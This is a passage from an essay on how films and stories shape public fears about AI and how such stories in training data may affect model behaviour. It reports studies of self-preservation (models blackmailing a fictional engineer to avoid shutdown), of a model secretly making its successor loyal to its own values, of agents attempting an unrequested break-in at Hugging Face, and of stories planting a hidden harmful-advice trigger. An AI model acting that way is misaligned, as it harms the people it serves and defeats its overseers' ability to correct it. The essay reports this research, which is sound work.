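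In *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, Szollosy calls public perceptions of robots and AI "hopelessly misinformed" by science fiction, but he thinks the stories reveal real anxieties that can't be dismissed as mere errors. He traces the demonising of robots to fears about the Enlightenment and industrialisation that are two hundred years old, roughly as old as Carlyle's complaint about people becoming mechanical in head and heart. If Szollosy is right, correcting the technical mistakes in *The Matrix* won't make the fear go away.

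### Do the films crowd out other problems?

Another complaint is that spectacular stories distract people from present harms. Paolo Bory and colleagues (2025) distinguish "strong AI narratives", about superintelligence and conflict between people and machines, from "weak AI narratives", about existing systems. They argue that the strong narratives are so widespread that they risk diverting attention and resources from current ethical, social and economic problems.

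Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews support this. The bad futures students described were nearly all strong narratives, while the good ones were weak. But the interviewers asked for extreme futures up to a century away, so it isn't surprising that few students talked about biased software. Their answers don't show that thinking about robot wars made them care less about that bias.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim more directly, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about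 catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that more of one fear must mean less of another, but it doesn't fully answer Bory and colleagues. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines that people read once, and films may affect people differently. They also measured only what individuals thought. Institutions might still neglect current harms, because a legislature has limited days for debate and a newspaper has only one front page.

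People who campaign about catastrophic risks have the opposite complaint, that films make their warnings look silly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks, found that a picture of the Terminator accompanied every early article about its work. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids put the same picture on harmless stories about AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, told Scientific American that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems are not malevolent.

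Vicsek and Pinter suggest this could do damage by leading people to dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. That is plausible, but their interviews weren't designed to test it. In the closest experiment, the one on autonomous weapons, the phrase "killer robots" made no difference to people's opinions. A picture of a metal skull may have a different effect from a phrase.

The Future of Life Institute has responded by sponsoring more hopeful stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to invent futures in which AI turns out well, and it has helped to fund a contest for television scripts. Such stories are hard to write, judging by Scientific American's descriptions of the results. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, but the plot depends on a murder. In one imagined future, a central AI distributes goods fairly. Asimov's Machines do much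 the same in "The Evitable Conflict", but they also quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence.

Vicsek and Pinter prefer a method called backcasting, in which workshop participants agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. One advantage is that nobody needs a plot. But Vicsek and Pinter accept that the results will make little difference unless people outside the workshop hear about them, and a good story is still one of the easiest ways to spread an idea.

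### "We saw the movie"

In September 2026 several people from inside AI companies issued public warnings, and journalists turned to the films again. On 20 September, in *Cineplexity*, a film discussion on the American public radio network NPR, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow talked about which films the warnings had brought to mind.

Scott Detrow, who had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years, mentioned the drones that AI now helps operate in the war between Russia and Ukraine. "Friends, we saw the movie," he said, and added that it had laid out what happens when people give AI too much power. Yudkowsky described this habit of treating fiction as evidence. The film shows what James Cameron thought would be exciting in 1984, so an argument against putting AI in weapons has to rest on something else.

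*The Matrix* came up because Detrow had interviewed Jacob Coxon, an AI whistleblower, earlier that month. Coxon had said that if AI went rogue, it would be able to "utterly dominate us". This reminded Detrow of the film's twist, that the machines took over long ago. Almost nobody in *The Matrix* has noticed the takeover, which would be impossible to miss in *The Terminator*. The comparison introduces mind capture, but Coxon was talking about how capable AI might become, not about illusions.

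Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, was bothered by the human batteries in *The Matrix* and found *Ex Machina* (2014) more useful. In it, a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in to die. The audience realises only at the end that it never knew what she was thinking. Brumfiel compared this with a recent incident in which, by his account, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated an attempt to break into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

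Brumfiel's use of fiction is easier to defend than Detrow's. He was discussing a real event and used the film only to help explain what bothered him about it, which was that people don't know how these systems will behave. He wasn't sure what to make of the warnings and doubted that the world was heading for "The Terminator" scenario just yet. The conversation was partly entertainment and doesn't represent the whole press, but in it the same film served as an image, a joke and a warning within a few minutes.

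### Stories in the training data

What people write about AI affects AI systems as well as people. Scientific American describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative got more hostile answers from it, apparently because the chatbot responded to how they treated it. Training is a more direct route. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, which includes film plots, fan fiction and arguments about Skynet. They then train it to behave as a helpful assistant.

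Since 2025, researchers have used the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* for the possibility that stories and discussions about badly behaved AI make AI behave badly. A misaligned system acts against what its makers and users intend. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains one way this might happen. A model continues text according to patterns it has learned, so if its instructions resemble the opening of a story about a scheming computer, it may play the part, even if it has no desires of its own.

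In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on different text. They then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

The model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned answer 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including characters such as HAL, the figure fell to 31 per cent. Adding documents about AIs that behave badly to the ordinary text raised it to 51 per cent, while adding documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9 per cent. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the text.

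Choosing at random between the two answers would give a score of 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is less alarming than it sounds. The rise also disappeared on a second set of questions that the added documents hadn't covered. But timing had a large effect, and the figure reached 73.5 per cent when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples at the very end of this stage of training.

The researchers then trained the models further to be useful assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, while the one with good examples stayed at 9 per cent. Surprisingly, the model that had seen bad examples throughout its training did better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent. This may be because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

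Little of this is specifically about fiction. The filter also removed technical writing on AI safety, and the added documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction passages. Tice and colleagues tested stories separately by rewriting out-of-copyright novels to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. The rewritten novels worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions, perhaps because most of a novel isn't about how the AI behaves. They didn't run the same test with stories about hostile AI.

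The results may not carry over to larger models either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a more capable model, using 230,000 of the same documents and then training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The good and bad examples still pushed answers to the original questions in opposite directions, but less strongly. The models trained on good and bad examples showed no consistent difference in ordinary conversations, and their average scores were about the same when they worked as agents. On one test, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the other.

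Anthropic is more confident that fiction matters. In 2025 tests, its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude took the test for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. The paper says Claude "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In one version of the tests, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its training in good behaviour applied less to another character.

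They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on invented stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65 per cent of runs to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting reasonable boundaries or keeping calm in a difficult conversation.

This is strong evidence that good stories can help, but much weaker evidence that bad ones caused the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove the science fiction and train the model again. They also found that a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in these tests almost to zero without any stories. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming a broader category than science fiction, "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

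Stories can change how an AI behaves even when they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user was rude, up from 0.3 per cent before, and in none where the user stayed polite.

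In other experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, it mostly talked about bees. If this also holds for fictional machines, which the researchers didn't test, a courteous assistant that turns on people, such as STEM in *Upgrade*, may be more of a problem than the openly hateful AM.

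Some readers have concluded that people should stop publishing stories about AI takeover. The AI Futures Project heard this about *AI 2027*, its detailed account of how a takeover might happen. Tice and colleagues used a passage from it to write one of their test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project replies that such stories can make AI models behave worse but are unlikely to be a major cause of bad behaviour. In an earlier experiment, documents about AIs that cheat at their tasks had made a model cheat more, but the AI Futures Project points out that the training gave those documents unusual weight. Even simple training in how to behave then removed most of the cheating.

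The case for silence is weak because the stories already exist in millions of copies, and a model that knew nothing about them would be less useful to anyone who wanted to discuss *The Matrix*. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well also worked much better than removing AI from the text. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it, so their writers still have to imagine the harm.
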